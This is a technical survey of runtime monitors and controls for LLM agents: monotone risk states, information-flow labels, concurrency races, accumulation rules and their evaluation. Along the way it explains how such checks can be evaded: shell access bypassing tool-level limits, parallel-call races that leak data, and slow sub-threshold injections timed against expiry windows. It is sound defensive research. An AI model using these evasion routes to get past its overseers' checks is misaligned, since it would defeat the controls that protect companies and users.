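Interception is the hardest condition to meet for agents that can run shell commands. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined coding agents including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that limits on which files an agent may touch held only inside the tool that implemented them. A shell command could reach the same files. It could also contact internal hosts, and no policy restricted outgoing traffic. A check inside the email tool therefore gives little protection if the agent also has a shell. The company has to enforce the rule in the operating system and the network, beneath both tools, or remove the shell from tasks that handle sensitive data.

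Labelling errors are harder to notice. Some come from careless descriptions of tools and sources, which let most attacks through in the ChainCaps tests, and others come from side effects. *RTBAS* (2025) warns that a tool's actual behaviour must match its declared information flow, since otherwise secret data could pass through the tool into something that other people treat as public. A wrong label on the agent's own notes does no harm within one task, because the state already covers whatever went into them, but it becomes harmful when another task opens the notes.

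The agent could change the state directly if its tools run under an account that can edit the runtime's storage. It could also change the state indirectly by producing text that the runtime accepts as permission. Running the tools under a separate account without access to that storage prevents direct edits. For permissions, *APPA* (2026) registers in trusted code who may approve an exception and how far that approval can go, so the model can't forge or widen an approval through anything it writes.

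Even with all three premises in place, the guarantee covers only data the agent has read. A refusal that depends on secret data can reveal something about that data. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a salary record exists because its request for the record is refused. Chinaei's runtime records each refusal and treats the next call as possibly influenced by it. Returning the same message for "forbidden" and "not found" is a simpler but partial remedy.

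### The three guards and three sessions of DSCC

DSCC, the Microsoft system that keeps a secrecy level and a sticky ban on transmission, applies three guards before each tool runs:

- the session record carries a ban, and the requested tool is outbound;
- the resource in the current call carries a ban, and the session's set of tools includes an outbound one;
- the combined policy computed before the session bans transmission, and the requested tool is outbound.

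If any guard fires, the runtime logs which security control the call would have violated, ends the session and permits no further tool calls. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions:

| Session | What the agent does | Session record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Reads public documents, queries a product catalogue, runs a script, posts a summary to Slack | Public throughout | Every call runs |
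| Salary data | Reads public documents and prices, queries salaries, then tries a cloud upload | Rises to Confidential with a ban at the salary query | The query runs, and the upload ends the session |
| Legal memo | Reads a restricted memo in its first call, then tries an external service | Rises to Restricted with a ban at once | The second call ends the session |

In the salary session, the runtime let the agent read the salaries and stopped the upload, so the agent could still have done an analysis that stayed inside the company. Read literally, though, the guard on resources would have triggered at the salary query itself, because the session already included an upload tool. Every designer has to choose whether to block the read or the send. Blocking the read keeps the data out of the model's context but prevents any internal work with it. That work is possible if only the send is blocked,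 but the runtime then has to catch every later attempt to send the data.

The sessions also appear to need a looser first phase than the paper describes. DSCC rejects any set of tools that combines Confidential data with an outbound tool, and the catalogue's database tool is rated Confidential. The salary session would therefore never have started, and the research session, which needs similar tools, probably wouldn't have either. With both phases on, the guards mainly catch documents that are more sensitive than the tool's declared level. They would catch much more in a company that skipped the first phase so that research sessions could run.

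### What to do when the state is too high

Ending the session, as DSCC does, is the simplest response and prevents further attempts, but it also stops harmless work. In the customer-email task, the agent could no longer save its notes because it had tried to send them.

A milder response is to remove only the tools that have become dangerous. Tallam calls this "Narrow". The agent continues with a strictly smaller set of capabilities, and later checks use that set. After the agent reads the customer emails, the runtime could withdraw external email and web uploads but leave file editing and internal messages. If the runtime also removes the withdrawn tools from the list the model receives, the model can plan without them instead of calling them and being refused.

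Narrowing preserves the guarantee only if the restriction lasts until the task ends, as a monotone state requires. Tallam's example restricts a tool for only a single call. The restriction must also reach every place that enforces permissions, or the shell will keep a right that the email tool has lost. Tallam measured only the decision-making core, which took a few microseconds per decision, and has not tested the whole architecture with live agents.

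Narrowing is one of the architecture's six responses. The others are pausing, escalating to someone with more authority, modifying the call, deferring it until a condition holds, and rolling back what has already happened. A modification could replace a customer's name with a code before a message goes out. Rolling back works for a database entry but not for a sent email.

The runtime can also require a person's approval. *RTBAS* halts when a call would break the information-flow policy and waits for the user to confirm it. No outbound call then runs above the permitted level unless someone approves it, so the guarantee depends on how carefully that person checks each call. An approval can release one call without lowering the state, in which case the next such call needs its own approval.

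A warning lets the call go ahead, so it gives no guarantee. It is most useful during a trial period, when a company wants to see what the rules would have blocked before it enforces them. Some runtimes, including *OpenClaw PRISM*, combine several responses in stages.

For most office tasks, narrowing is probably the best default, with a request to a person when the agent needs a specific exception. Ending the session makes more sense when the task wouldn't plausibly require the attempted call, such as sending credentials to an unknown address.

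### When two calls start at once

The proof assumes that calls happen one at a time, but many agents run several at once. *Ring-0 by Default* found that parallel tool calls and sub-agents wrote to shared files without locks or transactions, the standard ways to keep simultaneous changes from interfering with each other.

Suppose the agent starts two calls together. One exports customer emails into the file notes.txt, which so far contains only public text. The other sends notes.txt to the outside consultant. Without the lock in the pseudocode, this can happen:

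| Moment | Export call | Send call | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check passes | Waiting | Public |
| 2 | Not yet running | Check passes, because the state is Public | Public |
| 3 | Runs and fills notes.txt | Waiting | Confidential |
| 4 | Finished | Runs and attaches notes.txt | Confidential |

Both checks were correct when the runtime made them, but the customer data still left. The leak depended on the shared file. If the model had written the full text of the email before the export began, the text could not have contained the exported data. The danger comes from calls that fetch their content while they run, and from sub-agents that share files.

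Parallel calls can also make the state fall. For example, two reads, one Confidential and one Internal, might both start from Public and each compute a new state. If the Confidential read saves first and the Internal read saves second, the record ends at Internal. To prevent this, the runtime should fetch the stored state, join it with the new read's level, and save the result in one atomic operation.

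Programmers use the term "time-of-check-to-time-of-use race" for the gap between a check and the action it permits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this gap in language-model agents and proposed combining each risky pair of tools into one, so that nothing can happen between them. This helps with pairs that somebody has identified in advance.

The pseudocode avoids the race by holding the lock until the call finishes, but this makes the task's calls run one at a time. If a runtime knows a read's label in advance, it can hold the lock only while it checks the read and saves the raised state, then let the read run alongside others. For an outbound call, it keeps the lock until the call finishes. In the example, if the export gets the lock first, the runtime finds the state is Confidential when it checks the send, and refuses it. If the send gets the lock first, the export cannot start until the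 runtime has sent the old, public notes.txt.

### Reservations and rechecks

Locks become impractical when a call waits an hour for a manager's approval. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) studies this problem for rules about shared quantities, such as budgets and stock. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Each request passes when checked alone, but together they bring spending to 11. Peng calls this stale authorization, because the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

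Peng's system, MasuGate, is designed for policy-state serializability, which means the outcome must match the result of running the calls one at a time in some order, with each call checked against the state immediately before it takes effect. MasuGate does this by requiring every rule and action to declare which parts of the shared state it reads or changes, and by making calls wait for each other only if those parts overlap. In a test with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget that allowed 50, a system that checked and then acted without coordination let through about 79 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50.

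Coordinating only where parts overlap also gives higher throughput than using one lock for everything. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 operations per second, compared with 52.7 for a single global lock. For a risk state, throughput improves only across tasks, because every call within a task depends on the same record.

MasuGate offers three methods for long waits. Revalidation repeats the check when the approval arrives. A reservation sets the needed amount aside at the start so nobody else can use it. A hold locks the affected part of the shared state, so competing requests wait until the approver has decided. In a workload where a competing request always arrived during the wait, revalidation prevented every violation but invalidated every approval, while reservations and holds preserved every approval.

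A risk state can use a hold but not a reservation, because a secrecy level isn't a quantity that the runtime can set aside. While an email waits for approval, the runtime delays any read that would raise the task's state above the level the approver saw. Revalidation is simpler because the state only rises, so the runtime only needs to compare the current level with the level at the time of the request. It doesn't need to recheck calls it has already refused, because a call that was too risky at a lower level is still too risky at a higher one.

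MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the shared state goes through MasuGate, so an administrator's script that edits the database directly would break the guarantee. MasuGate also can't yet protect a call to an outside service the way it protects a database change. Peng suggests reserving the state, recording the intended call and then reconciling the record with what happened, but leaves the design to future work.

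### Running the command before deciding

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, approaches the problem from the other end. A shell command may start a script whose effects nobody can predict from its text, so the runtime can't look up the right labels in advance. Tether therefore runs the command first and decides afterward whether its effects become real:

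1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes don't touch the real files.
2. It traces the command's requests to the operating system, while a proxy holds any outgoing network request.
3. It translates the trace into simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
4. It checks those actions against the policy and the current labels, then either commits the changes or discards them.

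Tether keeps one label for the agent's context, which can only rise, and a separate one for each file. If the agent copies a sensitive file without displaying it, the copy becomes sensitive but the context does not, so the agent may still upload unrelated public files. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second.

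In the notes.txt case, this moves the check to when the file is about to leave, after the system has observed what the command read. Two commands that run at the same time would still need to commit one after the other, because Tether's proofs treat all actions as a single sequence. The proxy checks and forwards network requests while the command is still running, so if a later part of the command breaks a rule, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't recall requests already forwarded.

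Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system-administration agents. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs that fell within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% and wrongly blocked 9.7%. When it also received Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%, fewer than Tether.

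The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so results would probably be worse in a new environment. They estimate that 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other require a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted code change is malicious, which tracking data flows cannot provide. Some false alarms came from searches that opened every file in a folder, including secret ones, whether or not the agent used their contents. If the tracing misses an action, a label can be too low, so the labelling premise applies to the tracing as well.

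### A verdict that cannot be reversed

RiskGate, the system in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, has a property that resembles a monotone state but does a different job. Its pipeline combines the verdicts of several stages with a logical AND:

D = D₁ ∧ D₂ ∧ … ∧ Dₙ

Each Dᵢ is one stage's verdict. The call runs only if every verdict is "allow", so no later stage can reverse a refusal. The next call starts with a new D, which contains no record of what the agent has already read.

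Other parts of RiskGate do take history into account. PlanGovernor looks at a whole sequence of steps. In the paper's example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 limit that requires a second approval. The pipeline passes each transfer, but PlanGovernor adds them up and blocks the plan. Another component, the Autopilot, can tighten the pipeline's thresholds, but only a human operator can loosen them. Those thresholds are a kind of monotone state, but they record how strict the system has become about unusual behaviour, not what a particular task has read.

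The paper argues informally that simultaneous evaluations are safe, partly because a call that reads a threshold just before the Autopilot changes it finishes under the "stricter prior regime". This seems backwards. If thresholds only tighten, the earlier one is looser, so a call can pass under a threshold that no longer applies when it runs. This is another case of stale authorization, and the paper reports no experiments showing how often it occurs. Rechecking the threshold immediately before the call runs, while blocking changes to it until the call finishes, would prevent this.

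## Choosing between a maximum, a running total and a score that fades

The join used so far keeps the maximum risk level, so it never falls, and repeating a step does not raise it. A running total also never falls, as long as no step has a negative score, but each risky step raises it. A moving average also responds to repetition, but it can fall again. A designer therefore has to decide both whether the record may fall and whether repeating an action should count for more than doing it once.

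A maximum doesn't capture harm caused by repetition. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a planted log entry and keeps restarting a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. A maximum has the same value after the first restart as after the fiftieth.

### Four rules on the same steps

Suppose a monitor gives each step of a task a risk score r(t) between 0 and 1. The runtime could combine the scores in any of these ways, starting from zero:

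- a maximum, M(t) = max(M(t−1), r(t)), with an alarm at 0.20;
- a sum, S(t) = S(t−1) + r(t), with an alarm at 1.0;
- an exponential moving average, A(t) = 0.75 × A(t−1) + 0.25 × r(t), with an alarm at 0.20;
- the same average with a latch on the alarm.

The average keeps three quarters of its old value at each step and adds a quarter of the new score, so the effect of any one step halves within three steps. The sum has a higher alarm level because it grows with the length of the task. The table shows when each rule raises an alarm on invented sequences.

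| Step scores | Maximum | Sum | Average | Average with latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 at every step | Never | From step 6 | Never | Never |
| 0.01 at each of 100 steps | Never | At step 100 | Never | Never |
| 0.90 at step 3, otherwise 0 | From step 3 | Never | At step 3 only | From step 3 |
| 0.50 at steps 1 and 2, otherwise 0 | From step 1 | From step 2 | At step 2 only | From step 2 |
| 0.50 at steps 1 and 3, otherwise 0 | From step 1 | From step 3 | Never | Never |
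| 0 at every step | Never | Never | Never | Never |

In the first row, the maximum stays at 0.19 and the average rises towards 0.19 without passing it. The sum is 0.95 after five steps and 1.14 after six. If those scores were weak but real signs of an attack, only the sum would reveal the attack.

The second row shows the drawback of the sum, which reaches 1.0 even though nothing risky happens. With a limit *L* and a typical harmless score *h*, a harmless task sets off the alarm after *L*/*h* steps. Raising the limit to 10 would allow 1,000 harmless steps, but it would delay the alarm in the first row until step 53.

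An average can never exceed the largest score in it, so if both rules use the same alarm level, the average never raises an alarm unless the maximum already has. It needs a lower alarm level to detect anything the maximum misses. At the same level, its main benefit is fewer alarms from isolated spikes, because a single step after a quiet period has to score at least 0.80 to trigger it. The average also depends on timing. Two adjacent steps at 0.50 trigger an alarm, but a single quiet step between them keeps the average just below the alarm level, at 0.195.

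No rule helps in the last row, because if the monitor scores every step zero, the maximum, the sum and the average are all zero. This could easily happen in the customer-email task, where every step looks normal. The monotone state still works there because it depends on the data's label, not on a suspicion score. A maximum of suspicion scores raises its alarm at the same step as a check on single steps would, and the only difference is that the alarm stays on.

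### Letting risk expire

The risk entries in *OpenClaw PRISM* expire after a set time. The runtime adds to the risk score when it finds suspicious text in a message or a tool result. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and then stops the agent from creating sub-agents.

The case for expiry is that these entries are guesses. A security article can contain the same phrases as an attack, and one odd sentence on a web page shouldn't restrict an agent for the rest of a long job. PRISM also adds a limited amount of risk as a precaution when its separate scanning service fails to answer, even though the failure is not evidence about the text. In its tests, this led it to block some harmless training examples. If the added risk never expired, a brief network fault would restrict the agent until the task ended.

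With a score that fades, a small change in the expiry time can decide whether the runtime catches a steady pattern. Suppose, for simplicity, that each score counts in full for five steps and then disappears. Steps scored at 0.19 then never total more than 0.95, which is below a limit of 1.0. If each score lasts six steps, the total reaches 1.14 and crosses the limit. The paper acknowledges that PRISM's protection against gradual escalation depends on the expiry time and on the attacker's pace.

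There is no direct evidence of how much this accumulation helps. The paper's evaluation plan includes a test with session risk switched off, but the reported results compare whole layers of the system. On 80 cases, PRISM blocked 45.5% of attacks with only the component inside the agent's software, 54.5% with the scanner added, and 95.5% with the full system. Checks on the permissions and contents of tool calls probably explain most of the last increase, because they need no history.

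A runtime can let suspicion scores like these expire and still keep a secrecy label that does not.

### An average with a latch

Session Risk Memory (SRM), Chitan's module, uses the last of the four rules in the table, with the same numbers. The latch stops quiet steps from clearing an alarm, but it doesn't help with a sequence that never reaches the alarm level.

SRM takes its scores from a gate that judges each action against the agent's role. It estimates the session's normal score from the first three steps, then subtracts that baseline from every later score before averaging. Chitan does this because some jobs always look risky. Without the baseline, a security analyst reviewing access rights would set off the alarm by doing ordinary work. But a session that starts out dangerous gets a high baseline, which makes later danger look normal. Chitan accepts this and relies on the gate to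 catch attacks that begin immediately.

The design also includes a measure of how far each action departs from the session's earlier ones, but its weight is zero. SRM represents actions with a simple keyword method, which gave nearly any two different actions the maximum distance, so the measure carried no information. SRM therefore averages only the gate's scores.

Chitan tested SRM on 80 constructed sessions of six or seven steps each, half of them harmless and half attacks. The attacks slowly stole data, gradually expanded the agent's privileges, or skipped approvals.

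| | Gate alone | Gate with SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions detected | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Average step of detection | 4.05 | 4.45 |

These results don't fit the paper's stated rule for the combined system, which is to block a session if the gate blocks any step *or* if SRM's average reaches 0.20. The gate wrongly blocked 2 of the 40 harmless sessions, so under that rule the combined system should have blocked the same two.

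The later detection is also impossible under this rule, because the combined system acts as soon as either check does. Chitan reports that SRM detected 5 of the 40 attacks earlier than the gate, which should have lowered the average to about 3.9 or less. The figures would make more sense if SRM's average alone had decided the verdict, but the paper doesn't describe such a test. The paper's separate averages for the three attack types also imply an overall average of 4.78 for SRM, not 4.45.

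Even if the numbers were consistent, this test could not show that SRM catches slow attacks that a single-step check would miss, because the gate alone caught every attack.

### Counting repeated requests and denials

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, starts from a fixed score for each request and adds points for the agent's recent history. A payment starts at 35 points and a read at 0, and a sensitive resource adds 15. By default the runtime approves requests up to 39 points, sends those from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies the rest. In the current version, history adds:

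- 20 points after more than 10 requests for the same action on the same resource within a minute;
- 15 points after at least three such requests within five minutes;
- 15 points if the agent has accumulated enough denials in the past 24 hours.

Three denials within ten minutes also start a cooldown, during which the runtime blocks everything the agent requests. In one demonstration, the cooldown lasted five minutes. A cooldown resembles a latch, except that it ends by itself. Approved requests don't erase earlier denials, so an agent can't clear its record by mixing in harmless work, but the record fades as denials become more than 24 hours old. The record belongs to the agent, not the task, so it carries over into the agent's next task.

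Fernandez tested the rules with 500 identical payment requests, each worth 35 points without history:

| Requests | Points for history | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 35 | Approved |
| 3–10 | 15 | 50 | Sent to a person |
| 11–13 | At least 35 | At least 70 | Denied |
| 14–500 | Not calculated | Not calculated | Blocked by the cooldown |

The same scoring code approved all 500 requests when all history was set to zero, so the history counts account for the whole difference. But every request had the same timestamp, so no count could expire during the test. A slower series of requests would receive fewer history points, or none if it were slow enough. The test also measures repetition rather than harm, so a payroll agent making 500 legitimate payments from one account would get the same refusals.

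An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's requests together, which led to a false denial in one experiment. An agent made 11 harmless reads, each worth 0 points, and then requested a transfer from a sensitive account. The transfer should have scored 50 and gone to a person, but the reads added 20 points and the runtime denied it. The current version counts each combination of action and resource separately, which removed the false denial and still stopped a run of identical requests. However, requests spread over many resources no longer count toward the same total. Fernandez accepts this because three repetitions of any one combination still bring in a person.

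None of these counts would help in the customer-email task, because its three calls are all different and the runtime has not refused anything. The data label would still be necessary.

### Limits that rise after a warning

RATION, a system from Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, keeps separate running totals. It counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact someone else, and the tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes. Separate counts are easier to explain to a user than a combined score, because "three emails" is clear on its own.

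RATION takes some limits from the user's request. If the user says to send at most two messages, it blocks the third. It takes the other limits from past runs of similar tasks, setting the limit for each quantity at the 95th percentile, the value that about 95% of those runs stayed within. If there are fewer than 20 past runs, it uses the highest value among them.

When an agent reaches one of these learned limits, RATION holds the call and tells the model to reread the user's request. The model may then propose the same call again. RATION also multiplies the limit by 1.5, so a limit of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, then about 34. An agent that made 100 calls would be interrupted only six times.

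This leniency is reasonable because, by construction, about one legitimate run in twenty exceeds each limit, and a hard stop would make those tasks fail. But the restriction still loosens even though the counts never fall, so the runtime can refuse a call and allow the same call a moment later with no human decision in between. A restriction lasts only if the state never falls and the limit never rises. RATION also puts the question to the model, which an attacker may already have misled, although in a deployed product a person could answer instead.

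Du and colleagues switched on the controls one group at a time. They used telecom tasks from the DTap benchmark and the open-ended tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent read.

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
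| The user's limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Also a list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Also the learned limits | 6.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

The user's limits on totals more than halved successful attacks on AgentDyn without reducing the number of completed tasks. Adding the learned limits prevented about three quarters of the remaining successful attacks there, but made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. The learned limits may also have reduced the number of tasks completed on AgentDyn, though the margin of error on that figure is about 12 percentage points. Because the controls were added in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how well the learned limits would work alone.

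The best totals for a company to limit are therefore those that a user or a policy has already capped, such as money spent or messages sent. The limit has an obvious meaning, and reaching it is a good enough reason to stop.

### Adding unlike signals together

Mishra and colleagues combine three measurements of a conversation into one score:

- drift, or how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request;
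- disclosure, or how much of a sensitive profile the model has revealed;
- falling refusals, or whether the model has been refusing less often over the last few turns.

After scaling, the default score is 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals.

The disclosure measure shows most clearly why someone would add up disclosures, because a maximum misses facts that identify a person only in combination. Mishra and colleagues list the attributes that matter for each kind of entity, which for a person are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. The score rises faster as more of these are revealed. If the six attributes have equal weight and the conversation concerns one person, revealing three gives a score of 0.125, five give 0.58, and all six give 1.

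Mishra and colleagues state that this score cannot fall if the system only adds new disclosures to its record. This seems true only if the list of people and organisations is fixed in advance. Their formula divides by the largest total possible for everyone in the record, so adding a person increases the divisor. Suppose the model has revealed one person's whole profile, for a score of 1, and then mentions a second person's name. The score drops to about 0.50, even though no disclosure has been removed. Adding up the facts disclosed about each person into a separate score, then using the highest score, would prevent this.

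The other two measurements fall by design. Drift shrinks when the conversation returns to its opening topic. The refusal measure follows a trend, so it goes back to neutral once a model has stopped refusing altogether, which may be the most dangerous point in the conversation. The combined score needs an added latch to restrict an agent permanently.

The weighted sum is also a weak detector. Mishra and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The default weights gave about 0.60 on their first benchmark and 0.52 on a later one with more kinds of attack. A search for better weights raised the AUC on the later benchmark to 0.78, but it put 95% of the weight on falling refusals and none on drift. The refusal signal comes from a list of keywords, and it matched another model's labels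 on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

They therefore use the sum to explain scores and a small neural network for detection. The network takes the three measurements and other features of each turn as input. Trained only on synthetic conversations, it reached 0.92 on attacks written by people. The order and combination of the signals probably contain information that fixed weights lose. The network's estimate can still fall from one turn to the next, so a latch is still necessary.

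### What adding up gains over judging single steps

A standard remedy for the sum's trouble with long harmless tasks is to subtract a typical harmless score before adding. This method, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), dates from 1954. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, applies it to prompt injection:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + s(t) − k)

Here s(t) is a detector's score for the latest piece of text, and k is the median score of harmless text. The total g(t) falls when scores are below k, but Corll's monitor reports the highest total so far, which cannot fall. With a k of 0.02, the invented steps scoring 0.19 each add 0.17, so the total reaches 1.0 at step 6, as it did with the plain sum. Steps scoring 0.01 never add to the total.

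Corll compared this method with a plain maximum and with judging each piece of text alone. The first test used 9 attacks and 40 harmless runs:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each piece of text alone | 0.766 |
| Maximum over the run | 0.828 |
| CUSUM over the run | 0.858 |

The gain of 0.092, from 0.766 to 0.858, is hard to explain by chance (95% interval 0.025 to 0.155). But about two thirds of it came from taking the maximum, and the remaining difference between the maximum and CUSUM could be chance. Part of the gain may also come from ranking whole runs, since the first row ranks separate pieces of text instead.

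The attacks in that test each had at least one piece of text that stood out, which suits a maximum. To create slower attacks, Corll inserted four weak malicious instructions, each scoring below the detector's alarm level of 0.50, into otherwise harmless runs involving git, a tool for managing code. Other runs received four harmless insertions for comparison. Corll measured how much the insertions raised each score. The rise in CUSUM separated attacks from harmless runs with an AUC of 0.708, while the rise in the maximum gave 0.417, no better than guessing.

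This is the result one would hope for from a running total, but it rests on four attack runs from three tasks. Two of the six harmless runs had a larger rise than three of the four attack runs. Corll presents the result as a demonstration that the mechanism can work, not as an estimate of how well it works.

The same method failed on file downloads and shopping tasks, with an AUC of 0.167. The detector gave nearly everything there a score of about 0.42, whether malicious or harmless. Since the harmless baseline was about 0.43, the malicious text added nothing to the total. Corll tried baselines from 0.25 to 0.50, but the malicious insertions never built up a higher total than the harmless ones.

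Accumulation therefore fails whenever the detector scores harmful and harmless steps alike, whether the shared score is 0, as in the all-zero row, or 0.42. With Corll's detector, it also helps only within a narrow range of scores. Scores below about 0.43 to 0.45 add nothing, and a score of 0.50 sets off the single-step alarm anyway.

Before choosing a rule, it makes sense to run the single-step detector on tasks known to be harmless or harmful and compare the scores. If the harmful steps score slightly higher, a running total measured against a harmless baseline may combine many small differences into a useful alarm, though with some additional false alarms. If the scores are the same, it is better to use a different signal, such as the label of the data the agent has read.

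## Testing whether the state catches violations in time

A test of a monotone state has to show that the runtime stops violations before they do damage, without stopping most harmless work as well. This takes four measurements:

- the share of violations that the runtime stops before the irreversible step;
- how many steps of warning it gives;
- how often it raises a false alarm on harmless tasks that closely resemble the harmful ones;
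- how these results change when attackers know the design.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) marks three points in each harmful run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. In the customer-email task, the second and third points are both the email to the consultant. If the runtime checks every call before executing it, an alarm on that email is early enough, because the runtime can refuse to send it. Earlier warning matters mainly when a person has to respond or when the runtime cannot block the call.

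An alarm can also come too early. Gu and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes at the last preventable step or the one before. They count anything sooner as early, because it may stop harmless work. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and gives no credit for an alarm before the first wrong step. The paper tests a monitor that searches coding agents' actions for 847 suspicious patterns. The monitor's timing was no better than chance. It flagged 86% of the harmful runs, on average five steps before anything went wrong, but it also flagged 78% of clean runs of the same tasks.

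Early alarms are also based on less evidence. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) compares predicted risk in harmful conversations and their harmless counterparts. The average gap grew from 0.15 to 0.69 as the violation approached.

The harmless tasks need to resemble the harmful ones, or a crude rule can look accurate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that make an agent send out information from its memory. In harmless sessions, it flagged every case where the agent recalled something and then sent a message, such as looking up a deadline and emailing the team. The attacks differed from these cases only in the recipient, which the detector did not record.

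Scoring harmful and safe runs in pairs shows whether a rule flags safe runs along with harmful ones. Gu and colleagues matched 327 harmful runs with safe runs of the same tasks. A small model without special training flagged both runs in 55% of the pairs and judged both correctly in 36%. After training on when to intervene, it judged both correctly in 75.5%.

### SafetyDrift's experiment

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether a risk state can predict violations several steps ahead. They wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, research and communication, system administration, and code debugging. Claude Sonnet attempted each task about nine times in a simulated environment with files of varying sensitivity. This produced 357 traces, or records of complete runs, averaging 8.3 steps each.

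Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps with SafetyDrift's three-part state, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 traces to build the monitor and 72 to test it. At each step, the monitor updates the state and looks up how often tasks of the same category went from that state to a violation within a set number of steps. It raises an alarm if the estimated risk is above a threshold.

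| Monitor | Violating traces detected | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Model judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model judge, with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. It flagged 36 of 38 violating traces and 4 of 34 safe ones. These samples are small, so the rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms.

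The comparison seems to count only alarms raised before the violating step. The keyword rule flags every use of a network tool, and SafetyDrift's definition of a violation requires network use, so the rule should have flagged nearly all the violating traces by the time of the violation. Yet it scored low, and Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that its alarms often came too late. In a runtime that checks calls before running them, an alarm on the violating call would still be in time, so the table probably understates how many violations the keyword rule, and perhaps the model judges, could stop. The timing of alarms doesn't account for their false alarms, which were much more frequent than SafetyDrift's.

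More than half of the test traces contained a violation, which also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would in ordinary use. In the test, 36 of SafetyDrift's 40 alarms were correct. If only 1 task in 100 contained a violation, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 13 would be correct.

### Computing the risk of a violation

SafetyDrift makes its forecasts with an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. The chain is absorbing if, from any state, it can eventually reach one it cannot leave, which in SafetyDrift is the Violated state.

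Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances by counting 2,375 steps in the training traces. Each row below gives the current level, and the columns give the chance of being at each level one step later.

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
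| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

Elevated and Critical have the same 7% chance of a violation at each step, and neither leads back to a lower level. From either one, the chance of a violation within *n* steps is therefore

e(n) = 1 − 0.93ⁿ

From Mild, there is a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at Mild, and a 13% chance of moving to Elevated. In the last two cases, the task has *n* − 1 steps left in which to go wrong:

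m(n) = 0.13 + 0.74 × m(n−1) + 0.13 × e(n−1), with m(0) = 0

| Steps ahead | Risk from Elevated or Critical | Risk from Mild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 45.4% |

The paper gives 46.3% for five steps from Mild. The small difference comes from rounding in the published matrix.

Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that Mild is more dangerous than Critical in the matrix because the matrix mixes four kinds of task. Mild occurs disproportionately in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while Critical occurs in every category. When they calculated the risks separately for each category, the five-step risk in communication tasks was 85.1% from Mild and 96.9% from Elevated. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every level. The level alone was therefore a poor guide to danger,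 and the monitor needed to use the task category as well.

### Why eventual violation has probability 1

In this model, every agent eventually commits a violation with probability 1. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the monotone design, but monotonicity alone does not guarantee it, because a state that cannot fall could still stay at Mild forever. The result also requires that Violated be reachable from every level and that the chain have no other way to stop.

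From Critical, for example, the chance of avoiding a violation for *n* steps is 0.93ⁿ, which is about 48% after ten steps and less than 0.1% after a hundred. It approaches zero as the agent continues, as it would with any fixed chance of failure per step above zero.

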